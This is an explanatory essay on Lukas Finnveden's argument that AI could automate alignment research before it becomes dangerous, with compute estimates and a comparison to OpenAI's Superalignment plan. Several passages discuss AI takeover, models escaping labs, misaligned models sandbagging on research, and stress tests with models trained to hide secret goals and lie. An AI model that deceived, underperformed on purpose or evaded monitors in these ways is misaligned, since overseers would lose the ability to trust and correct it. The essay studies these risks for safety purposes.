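# Lukas Finnveden on whether AI can automate alignment research in time

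## What Finnveden's post argues

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment research develops methods for making AI systems aligned and for checking that they are. Capabilities research develops methods for making AI systems able to do more. People in both fields write code, train models and run experiments, so an AI system that becomes good at one kind of research will probably be useful for the other at about the same time.

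Much of the concern in the field is about superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If developers build it before anyone knows how to align it, it might take control away from people, which researchers call AI takeover. Some researchers hope to avoid this by handing much of the alignment work to automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do this research with little human help.

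Lukas Finnveden examined whether AI can automate alignment research in time in "Some thoughts on automating alignment research", a short post published on 26 May 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites where many alignment researchers share informal work. He argues that AI could do a vast amount of alignment research before it becomes able and motivated to take over, but that having to rely on this on a short deadline would be dangerous.

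Finnveden worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, when he wrote the post, but he wrote it in his own name. He has a degree in computer science from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and had been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought, a research organisation that lists him as an affiliate. He is now an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

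The post did not attract much attention. By May 2025 it had 30 points and four comments on LessWrong, while a companion piece Finnveden had posted twelve minutes earlier, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, had 58 points and 14 comments. Others have since examined the same question at greater length. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), for example, discusses the different ways the attempt could fail.

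### Useful research from weaker models

Finnveden begins by conceding that he knew of no alignment method that was particularly scalable or particularly competitive. A scalable method would keep working as AI systems became far more capable, and a competitive one would let a developer who used it keep up with one who did not. He also concedes that anyone who had to align a superintelligence with the methods of 2023 would be in trouble.

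But the methods may only have to get useful alignment research out of models well short of superintelligence, before any model has both the capability and the motivation to take over. That research would then be used to align the next, stronger models. Finnveden expects the weaker models to be available in very large numbers, the subject of the companion piece, and thinks they will be easier to align than one brilliant model that does the same amount of work.

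Finnveden's argument that it would be easier to align a model for this one job depends on the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Developers train a model partly by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. Outer alignment is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour, so that a model that earns high reward is doing what its developers want. Inner alignment concerns the goals the model acquires through training. A model might earn high reward throughout training because its goal is to do the task, or because it has some other goal that high reward happens to serve.

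Outer alignment looks very hard for an AI system that is supposed to act well in every part of life, because someone has to specify what acting well means in each part. Finnveden argues that developers who only want progress on alignment need much less. They have to be able to recognise dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the servers, and progress on sub-problems of alignment. For example, if a model proposes a new test for detecting when other models lie, its developers need to know whether the test is any good and whether the model tampered with anything while working on it.

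For the first of these tasks, he suggests that developers might train models to imitate productive human researchers. This would reduce the need to judge each result on its merits but not remove it, because someone must still identify the productive researchers and notice when a model's work departs from theirs. Much depends on whether people can recognise good work, and in later comments on LessWrong, Finnveden wrote that he is "definitely pretty worried" about their ability to judge it.

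Finnveden admits in a footnote that none of this solves inner alignment, but he gives two reasons to think the problem is more manageable in weaker models. First, bad goals would probably be easier to notice in them. Second, as long as a model is not superintelligent, developers can reduce its opportunities to cause a catastrophe or escape from the lab, and can train many other AI systems to detect and report such attempts.

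These points are reasonable, but they concern preventing disaster. A model with the wrong goals could stay within its limits, attack nothing, and still do worse research than it could. The 2023 post does not discuss this possibility. Finnveden addressed it later in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, where he proposes that developers offer misaligned AI systems some form of payment, in part so that they stop "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) on tasks such as alignment research. Another of his posts, *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research), deals with an obstacle to such offers. Developers routinely test their models with made-up scenarios, which gives a model good reason to doubt that the payment will arrive.

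### How much time there would be

The post that sets out this hope also calls worlds that depend on it "fundamentally scary", because nobody knows which capabilities will come first. Models might become good at alignment research well before they become dangerous, or only afterwards, when it would be too late to use their help safely.

Even if that goes well, the time may be short. Finnveden expects AI to become helpful for alignment research at around the same time as it becomes better at capabilities research, which would speed the arrival of stronger AI. He writes that once AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence will be "years or months away", unless developers deliberately and collectively slow down.

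He relies for this on Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and about a 25% chance that it would take less than one. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow in under a year, again if humanity did not choose to go slower. He described his probabilities as "very much in flux" and not robust.

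Davidson also gave figures for AI research and development alone, which is closer to what Finnveden has in mind, and they imply a slower transition. The chance that AI goes from automating 20% of that work to all of it in under three years drops to about 30%, and there is still about a 30% chance that it takes more than a decade. But a threefold speed-up would come some way into the transition. Davidson's somewhat aggressive guess is that progress would be about 1.8 times as fast once AI had automated 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, so a tripling would presumably need much more automation, with correspondingly less time left.

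"Years or months" is therefore a fair reading of Davidson's central estimates, but Finnveden states it more confidently than those estimates justify. The range also covers very different situations, since five years of work with strong AI help would be far more comfortable than five months.

Finnveden sorts dangerous capabilities by how much their danger depends on who has them. At one end of the spectrum are capabilities that do harm only if sufficiently incautious people develop and deploy them. At the other are capabilities that would make a model dangerous even if a cautious developer combined it with the best alignment techniques available. The first kind matters for estimating how long the world has before somebody reckless causes a takeover, assuming that regulation or persuasion has not worked. The second kind matters for estimating which models a maximally cautious developer can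 use at all, and how much those models can speed up alignment research.

A careful developer might therefore be able to work safely with a model that would be disastrous in a less careful competitor's hands. Automated alignment research would have to happen after models become useful but before they become too dangerous for anyone to use. The length of that period depends partly on how far behind the less careful competitors are and whether anyone can get them to wait.

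### Strategic conclusions

Finnveden puts great weight on governance, coordination and concern about the risks among companies and governments. He argues that early AI systems, if they are good at every part of alignment research, could quickly make years of human technical work obsolete. How much people finally understand about alignment may therefore depend less on how much research they did in advance than on how willing and able the key actors are to slow down towards the end and study the dangers. The ability to coordinate may be harder to produce at the last minute, because it could rest on precedents and agreements made beforehand.

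Finnveden thinks developers could still use AI assistance during a slow-down. He thinks this would be much safer than using it in a race, provided that many people were watching and had ample opportunity to stop if something looked wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training runs to tighten its safeguards. In a comment on whether its competitor Anthropic should do the same, Finnveden wrote that even a symbolic pause would be better than nothing. He would prefer that Anthropic publish the safety standard it thinks current models require, ideally pause any training that does not meet it, and give the public enough information to check.

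Finnveden's view of automation also affects which technical methods seem worth having. A method that fails at some level of capability can still be very useful if it works at the present level, because the models it aligns can help align the next ones. His example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Critics had pointed out that debate may not bring out "inaccessible information", roughly what a model knows but people cannot check. Finnveden accepts this, but says the prospect of automation moves him towards thinking that really well-executed debate could be great.

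A similar argument applies to methods that are too expensive for ordinary commercial use. A developer that is ahead of its rivals and worried about alignment can accept inefficiency for a while and use that time to develop something better. It could have people check the model's output at great length. It could also give feedback on how the model reached a suggestion instead of on how well the suggestion turned out in practice. This process-based feedback has a considerable drawback. In the companion piece, Finnveden notes that anyone who took it seriously might have to judge AI-written code without testing it. The developer also can't sacrifice too much capability, because a model that is too weak can't speed up the research.

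Finnveden says that even if AI may soon do alignment research faster, part of the value of doing it now is learning enough about the problem to make it easier to automate. If developers are ever able to put huge numbers of weaker models to work, having well-scoped problems ready for them would help a great deal. A vague request to "solve alignment" gives a model little to work on and its supervisors little to check.

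Another large part of the value of research done in advance comes from the possibility that AI won't speed up some kinds of alignment research much before the risk of takeover becomes serious. People would then have only what they had worked out themselves. Finnveden therefore considers it a bad sign when a plan needs a large speed-up, and thinks plans are better the less they rely on one. This is somewhat in tension with his suggestion that slowing down could matter more than research done in advance, but the two are compatible because he is spreading effort over several possible futures without claiming to know which will happen.

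### Assumptions and open questions

Most of Finnveden's claims in the post are conditional. He does assert that significant automation of alignment research is a real possibility, that it could rescue an otherwise hopeless situation, and that a collective slow-down would be much safer than a race, but he does not say that the rescue is likely. The post's one calculation estimates how much research a developer could get done during a pause, and it illustrates the optimistic end of a wide range.

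That optimistic case assumes what Finnveden calls a cautious coalition, a leading group of developers willing to stop advancing capabilities when the danger becomes too great. The group must also be competent enough to put safeguards in place, assess the risks as it goes and decide correctly when to continue. He finds it very easy to imagine well-intentioned people getting this catastrophically wrong. A model may also be safe without anyone being able to know it. A cautious developer can use only the models it has good reason to trust, and these may be considerably weaker than the strongest models that are in fact safe.

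One of the few commenters on the post was more hopeful. If developers build AI systems whose goal is to find out what people want and act on it, the commenter argued, those systems will recognize that they need to understand human values better, and a rapid rise in their abilities will bring a great deal of intelligence to alignment work. This may be true if training has already given the systems the right goal, but that requires inner alignment, the part of the problem that Finnveden leaves unsolved.

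Finnveden's argument should make readers more optimistic if they had already considered that AI might speed up capabilities research, but had never considered that it might speed up alignment research too. He says he does not know whether readers who meet both ideas at once should raise or lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

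## How much research a pause could buy

Finnveden's estimate of what a leading developer could achieve during a pause depends on a calculation in the companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

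### From training to running

Suppose a model has p parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains it for N seconds on m tokens (short words or parts of words) per parameter, or mp tokens in all.

The finished model needs kp arithmetic operations to produce one token, where k is a constant. Learning from one token takes about three times as many, because the computer runs the model and then works backwards through it to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as running it. Training therefore takes 3kp × mp = 3kmp² operations, or 3kmp²/N per second. If the developer then uses the same hardware to run the model, at kp operations per token, it gets 3mp/N tokens per second.

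According to this formula, a developer with a larger model can generate more tokens per second. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed for each token, but it also doubles the amount of training text, so the developer needs four times the hardware to finish training in the same time. That hardware can then generate twice as many tokens per second. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a developer that spent a year training a model of 100 trillion parameters could generate about 200 million tokens per second, or two billion with a model ten times larger.

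Finnveden took the ratio of 20 from the Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 findings about how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. He put the world's stock of graphics chips and Google's AI chips in early 2023 at about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and supposed that a developer had a quarter of it, 10²¹, for a year. That would be enough to train a model with about 11 trillion parameters and then produce about 23 million tokens per second. (One line of the post gives 16 trillion parameters, but 11 trillion matches the stated result.) He thought a quarter was probably too high, since many of those chips don't have enough memory for such a model.

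Developers can train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained 47 models and found that quality keeps improving up to 10,000. If a developer with a fixed training budget uses 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the model will be a tenth of the size, so the same hardware can produce ten times as many tokens per second. The smaller model would be less capable than the best one the developer could have trained on that budget.

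The supply of hardware has also grown a great deal. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates at 1,979 trillion operations per second. By that measure, Finnveden's imaginary developer had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone about 1.7 million. The amount of hardware that Finnveden described as a quarter of the world's supply in 2023 was therefore less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because Finnveden counted ordinary graphics chips too and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only chips made for AI.

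The supply of AI labour that Finnveden imagined now looks modest, because computing capacity has kept growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in one year. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

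### The coalition estimate

Finnveden applies these numbers to a cautious coalition whose competitors need X months to reach its current level of technology. In his simple model, the coalition keeps this lead until any further advance would carry a significant risk of takeover. It then stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment.

He supposes that at this point the coalition's model can safely make as much alignment progress with 100 tokens as an average human researcher makes in one second of work. The model produces these tokens in ten parallel streams of ten. At 50 tokens per second, each stream takes a fifth of a second, so the virtual researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so in a month it does 15 months of human work.

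Finnveden concludes that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. The 15 months follows from his assumptions, but the 15,000 is too low. One virtual researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens per second, or 500 in total, so 23 million tokens per second would support 46,000 virtual researchers.

The mistake is in a footnote. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, 23 million tokens per second make 230,000 researcher-seconds every second. Finnveden divides this by 15 to get the number of researchers. He should have divided by 5, because the 15 includes the threefold gain from working round the clock, which doesn't change how much a virtual researcher does in any one second.

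The slip makes his result three times too small, but it doesn't undermine the argument, since he says he "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens. That figure matters much more than the slip, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Tokens per researcher-second | Virtual researchers | Months of work each does in a month | Total researcher-months per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, as published | 15,000 | 15 | 225,000 |
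| 100, corrected | 46,000 | 15 | 690,000 |
| 1,000, with the extra tokens in parallel | 4,600 | 15 | 69,000 |
| 1,000, with the extra tokens in sequence | 46,000 | 1.5 | 69,000 |

At 1,000 tokens the total falls tenfold in both cases, but the difference between them would matter a lot to a developer in a hurry. In the last row, each virtual researcher is hardly faster than a human one, so a project with many steps that depend on each other would take nearly as long as it does now.

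A LessWrong commenter offered a little evidence on the real figure, pointing to a coding system, one of the best of late 2024, that used a median of 2.6 million tokens to fix one software problem. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, that equals seven hours of human work, which seems too long for a typical bug fix. Another commenter argued that an automated researcher that uses many tokens would also be hard to develop, because at 1,000 or more per researcher-second the developer would have to wait through a very long run for each piece of feedback. The commenter expected quick improvement at ten tokens or fewer.

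Finnveden also gives a larger version, in which the coalition trains its model with 1,000 times the computation in four months instead of twelve. He calculates that this would provide 1.5 million researchers, which the same correction raises to more than four million. But the coalition would need about 3,000 times as much hardware as in the first version. That is equivalent to 1.5 billion H100s, nearly a hundred times what the world had running at the end of 2025.

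The coalition could also keep making its models more productive during the pause without making them more dangerous, for example by finding cheaper ways to run a model it can already control. Finnveden cites a separate analysis in which this yields 10 to 1,000 times more research. Some of the effort could go into demonstrations of risk that might persuade other companies or governments to slow down.

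### Whether quantity can replace quality

These totals add up a very large number of small contributions, and Finnveden argues in the companion post that early automated research will look like this. There are far fewer than 23 million human AI researchers, so if one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's time, AI would already be doing much more research than people. AI should therefore overtake people while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. It would do so by thinking at great length, splitting problems among many copies, or generating many solutions and choosing the best.

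In a footnote, he says this assumes numbers and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will go on doing most AI research until some model finally "gets it" and overtakes them by a huge margin. This would be bad for the coalition, because the first model able to do the work might also be the first one too dangerous to use. Adding copies helps when a problem splits into parts or when a good answer is easy to pick out from a thousand bad ones, but it helps much less when every copy is missing the same idea.

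Models that improve by thinking longer before they answer fit this picture somewhat less well. After OpenAI showed its o1 and o3 models, a commenter on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* wrote that extra computation when answering can raise the quality of the work as well as its quantity, so "lots of mediocre thinking" might be the wrong description. The commenter also noted that models had become faster instead of slower. By then 100 tokens per second was common, and specialised hardware could reach 1,000. In the coalition estimate, doubling the speed of each stream would mean half as many researchers working twice as fast, so the total would stay the same.

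Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps can still count as mediocre thinking. What mattered more to him was whether people could still supervise it easily, and he gave four reasons to think they could:

- If developers do little training on whole chains of thought, each step will be in English and simple enough for a person to follow.
- Training on whole chains is expensive, so developers might avoid it by default or accept the cost of avoiding it.
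- Even after such training, the thinking might stay fairly readable.
- If a model reaches a good recommendation by thinking in something like English, it should be possible to summarise the argument for people. They could then reward arguments they recognise as good, without testing whether the recommendation works.

He thought o3's training on whole chains had probably been enough to undo most of the first two, but not the others. He also conceded that long chains are somewhat harder to supervise than parallel ones, because a supervisor looking at a middle step may need to know everything before it.

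The exchange led him to put the point better. Danger seems to rise with how much computation a model does before it produces something a person can read or gets feedback, especially feedback based on real-world results. Increasing the total computation spent on running models seems to add much more usefulness relative to the danger it adds. On this view, a coalition could safely run an enormous number of tokens if people could check on the models often enough.

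### Experiments and human review

The estimate uses the whole training cluster to run the virtual researchers, leaving none of it for their experiments. Much alignment research consists of training and testing models, which takes a lot of hardware. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its R&D computing power went to research and experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training runs of the models it released.

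Suppose that experiments need five times as much computing power as the virtual researchers who design them. One-sixth of the cluster would then run the researchers, enough for about 7,700 of them. They would share the remaining 420,000 or so H100s for experiments, about 55 each. Since each researcher thinks five times as fast as a person, that is about 11 chip-hours of experiments for every hour of human-speed thought, enough for small tests but not for training anything large.

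However, Finnveden counts only the machines that trained the model, and a coalition might have other hardware. A company like OpenAI has many more machines. Some alignment research, such as theory or the close study of an existing model, needs fewer experiments. A lack of computing power would therefore probably shift research towards questions that need less of it, and it would considerably slow work on questions that need more.

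Human supervision could be a tighter limit. Finnveden warns that if the alignment methods depend on it, the supervisors may be too few or too slow, which "could dramatically curtail" what the AI systems achieve. The corrected estimate triples the amount of work to supervise. If each researcher-month of output needed just one hour of human review, the coalition would have 690,000 hours of reviewing to do every month. Two hundred qualified reviewers working 160 hours each would get through 32,000 hours, or about 5% of the work. The coalition would need more than 4,300 reviewers to cover everything.

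These figures are invented, and a laboratory wouldn't need to review everything equally. Most research attempts fail, and AI systems could discard many of the failures before any person saw them. But someone would have to trust those systems to discard the right ones. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on automated alignment research, accepted in Daniel Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that with millions of virtual researchers, people couldn't look at everything and give detailed feedback.

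An hour may also be far too little. Finnveden imagines the AI researchers inventing new programming languages and writing huge programs in them. A person asked to settle a debate about whether one line creates a security weakness would first have to learn the language. Meanwhile, the virtual researcher, which does a human month of work in two days, would either wait or carry on without an answer.

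### Automation task by task

The coalition estimate assumes a virtual researcher can fully replace a human one. Finnveden calls this unrealistic, because AI systems have different strengths from people and some tasks will be harder to automate than others. He suggests it might be better to assume that AI takes over one task at a time, and that once it can do a task, developers can get as much of it done as they like at little cost.

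This puts an upper limit on the speed-up. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and at no cost, people still have to do the remaining 1 − f, so research can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI does 99 hours of a 100-hour project, the project still takes one hour, a hundredfold speed-up. Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold speed-up. Finnveden's threshold for a significant contribution, a threefold speed-up, would require AI to do at least two-thirds of the work.

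Leike reasoned similarly. He told Filan that he expected AI to replace one type of task after another while people concentrated on whatever was left, and that getting a lot of work out of the system would mean automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the limit from 100 to 1,000.

The work that remains at that stage is unlikely to be easy. It might include choosing what to work on, deciding whether a surprising result is real and judging when a model is safe enough to use. Waiting for experiments to finish also limits the speedup. If it takes up a tenth of a project's duration, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however many virtual researchers the coalition has.

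The formula gives the limit for a fixed group of people doing a fixed mix of tasks, and a pause could change both. A coalition that stopped its capabilities research could move those researchers to the alignment work that AI could not do. It could also choose lines of research that rely more on the tasks AI does cheaply. Even so, it seems safer to expect a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up than a workforce of 46,000, because the larger figure requires AI to do every part of the job adequately, including the parts nobody has a good test for.

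### Keeping the lead

How much research the coalition can do during a pause depends on the length of its lead as well as on what it can do each month. Finnveden's coalition keeps its lead only while none of its technology leaks and it moves as fast as its competitors will when they reach the same stage. If those competitors would use AI to speed up their own capabilities research, the coalition has to do so first, and at some point that becomes very dangerous. He expects a real coalition to become more careful gradually and to lose some of its lead before the pause.

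The length of the lead depends on who joins. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2025. A coalition of all the large American developers would be in a stronger position than either company alone. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

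Theft could suddenly end the coalition's lead. A model that can do the work of thousands of researchers would be extremely valuable, and if someone stole it, the coalition's main effect would have been to help incautious developers build superintelligence sooner. Finnveden therefore thinks such a project would need exceptional information security.

Caution would also cost the coalition money. Finnveden doubts that a project could develop expensive models for long without selling access to them, and selling access is likely to reveal something about how they work. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and it rents nearly all of its hardware, so the bills would continue during a pause. Turning customers away would be costly too, because demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, as Jaime Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* If the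 coalition kept serving customers, it would have less hardware for its virtual researchers.

Stopping at the right moment would be a very large commitment for any company. Finnveden says it could require broad support inside the organisation, promises made well in advance, or pressure from regulators. The coalition could also lose most of its research output if it couldn't show that a safe model needing 100 tokens per researcher-second was safe, and had to use a weaker one needing 1,000. Finnveden notes that how much work a coalition can safely automate depends partly on preparation. If it had done a lot of alignment research beforehand, it could show that stronger models were safe and would get more work done each month.

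## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and the dispute over timing

On 5 July 2023, almost six weeks after Finnveden's post appeared, OpenAI announced that it would try to automate alignment research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

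OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over the four years. Leike told Filan that the total included hardware the company had ordered but not yet received, and that no one had ever made a larger single investment in alignment. The team had about 20 people, and Leike thought it was unlikely to grow beyond a hundred because most of the workers would be AI systems.

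### How the plan was supposed to work

OpenAI would first have to align the automated researcher. It divided this job into training, validation and stress tests.

The usual training method in 2023 was to reward a model for answers that people rated highly, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI hoped to overcome this limit partly through scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge answers. In Leike's example, one model writes code and another points out a bug, so the person only has to confirm that the bug is real. The team also studied generalization, or how a model trained on problems people can judge behaves on problems they can't. It split existing sets of problems into easy ones, which a small model could solve, and harder ones, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set.

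Leike wanted to validate the model with tests it had not been trained to pass, so that a pass would be independent evidence. Researchers could search automatically for bad behaviour, or look inside the model for signs of deception. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, although Leike admitted that the explanations weren't very good. He also suggested training two models by different methods and using each method to check the model trained by the other.

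In the stress tests, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. Leike would give a model a harmless secret goal, like getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and find out how much help the model needed to lie consistently. If the team couldn't distinguish this model from an honest one, the team would have little reason to trust its checks on the real automated researcher.

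The first automated researcher would work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, which would do the same for the next, as the newsletter *AISN #14* explained. Leike expected the later generations to need very different methods, perhaps with mathematical guarantees, and said nobody knew what those methods would look like. Errors could also accumulate from one step to the next. If there were ten steps and each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%.

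### A deadline without a pause

OpenAI and Finnveden both wanted AI labour to make up for the shortage of human alignment researchers, but made different assumptions about how this would happen.

| | Finnveden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | As much alignment research as it safely can | Nearly all alignment research |
| How good the AI must be | Possibly well below human level, with very many fast copies | Roughly human-level, but better at some tasks and worse at others |
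| Who slows down | The leading developers, when further progress would risk a takeover | Nobody |
| Time available | The leaders' lead over their competitors | Four years |
| What counts as failure | AI can't help enough without becoming dangerous, or developers misjudge the danger | The team can't convince other researchers that it has solved the problem |

The most important difference is that OpenAI's plan does not include a pause. In Finnveden's account, the time for research comes from a coalition that stops advancing capabilities while it is still ahead. OpenAI gave itself four years to finish the research but did not propose that it or anyone else hold back stronger models until then. If some company built superintelligence after two years, the remaining two would be of no use.

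Leike was aware of this. He planned to know after two years which alignment techniques would work and to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three, which left one year to use it. His team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful". He said that if models stayed too weak, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive early, the team would have to change its plan.

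Filan asked what would happen if the models were ready on time but the alignment methods weren't. Leike answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public, and that its next step would depend on whether it could get more time. He worried about a situation where a company's model was probably aligned, a few experts still had doubts, and each week of delay meant perhaps a billion dollars in lost income. Finnveden thinks a developer in this situation would need commitments made in advance. Leike hoped to avoid this situation by getting much better at measuring alignment.

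### Which research would speed up first

The timing dispute arises because an AI able to do alignment research could probably improve AI too. Filan also asked what would be left for such an AI to do. An automated alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong. Anyone who could already trust a system like that might seem to have solved the hard part.

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and concludes that the plan can work only if the automated researcher is easier to align than a fully general AI. Leike thought it was, because a superintelligence would have to behave well in far more kinds of task and people would need much more confidence in it. This answers Filan's question well, but a model could be easier to align than a superintelligence and still be too dangerous to use.

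Leike called that an empirical matter. He proposed measuring how well each model could do things like copy itself out of the company's servers, and comparing this with how much it helped with research. People still disagree about what such a comparison would show. In a discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, one participant argued that AI was improving faster at research skills such as mathematics than at covert sabotage. Another expected AI to pose significant risks before it sped up research much.

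In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen argues that capabilities research will speed up first because its results are easier to check. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheaper or raises its scores, but has no comparable test for a theory about an AI system's goals. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated alignment research but accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

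Even a short delay in speeding up alignment research could matter. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives an example in which AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but does the same for alignment research only in 2032. By then, capabilities research would have made the equivalent of 20 years of progress at the old speed. The post scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, and the post forecasts that most capabilities areas will reach a tenfold speed-up first.

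Most of that gap comes from the judgement about the quality of feedback, which favours capabilities research. If it were given no weight, the two averages would be almost equal. The other of the two most heavily weighted factors is how little an area depends on computing power, which favours safety research and nearly cancels out the effect of feedback. Its weight would have to more than double to close the gap. The scores are rough, since they combine the author's judgement after about a week's work with ratings from three AI models.

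Scores vary widely around the average within each field. Research on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned system can do, and tests for dangerous capabilities both score higher than research on better algorithms for the initial training of large models. Alignment theory scores lowest by a wide margin. A company might therefore get a lot of early help with testing and containing its models, but much less with understanding how to align a superintelligence.

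### Leike's replies

Leike gave Filan three reasons to think alignment research could keep up. One was that training a large new model takes a few months, during which the alignment team can use the system it already has. That could be enough time if the system were as productive as Leike hoped. He spoke of thousands of years' worth of work every week, and the corrected version of Finnveden's coalition estimate is about 13,000 researcher-years a week.

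But a company can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. It can train the existing model further, run it more efficiently or build better tools around it. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives its two highest scores to such tools and to efficiency. Initial training, which Leike's reply depends on, has the lowest score of the five capabilities areas because it needs so much hardware. The reply is right about initial training but much weaker for the other areas. Leike himself thought a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI abilities, was "reasonably likely", and compared it to game-playing systems that had improved a lot from week to week.

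His second reason was that alignment is the smaller field, so it would gain more if AI helped both fields equally. This depends on what "equally" means. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that there were about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. If AI makes each of them ten times as productive, capabilities research still has more than 300 times as much labour. If each field instead gets 10,000 virtual researchers, alignment research grows 34-fold and capabilities research grows by only 10%, which reduces the ratio to about 11 to one.

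Leike's reply therefore works if alignment gets a much larger share of the AI researchers than it has of the human ones. Companies set that share when they divide up their computing power. The 20% that OpenAI promised would have been a very large share for alignment, so the promise mattered to the argument about timing as well as to the team's budget.

Leike's third reason was that a useful system doesn't need the long-run goals that might make it dangerous. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a finished paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires some idea of the whole project. Leike replied that developers could describe the wider aim in the instructions and train the system on whether people liked its suggestions, without waiting years to see how the research turned out.

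AI systems have since become very useful for small research tasks, as Leike expected, but larger decisions have been harder to hand over to them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, but that people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and judge which questions matter. Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

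Some evidence suggests faster change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, though choosing one good step is a much smaller job than directing a research programme.

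Like Finnveden, Leike would accept a weaker system if its training were safer, because an automated alignment researcher would not have to compete for customers. Contrary to what he imagined, OpenAI's researchers now use Codex, a coding agent that the company also sells.

### The end of the team

Lermen's other objection is that most companies won't use the time for alignment even if they have it. A commenter answered that critics should assume the plan is carried out by a company that is really trying and has some lead. That is a fair way to judge whether the plan could work, but OpenAI's record is more relevant to whether a company will carry it out.

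The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, citing about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

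These sources said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One source said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the source said the chip shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

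When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and promised to keep increasing the company's safety work. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theorizing about how to make much stronger ones safe.

The team never built an automated alignment researcher, so its closure is not evidence about whether one would have worked. The team's end does support the objection about companies' priorities, because OpenAI had publicly promised it a specific share of computing power and, by these accounts, the team still lost out when competing for chips.

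### Automated research in 2026

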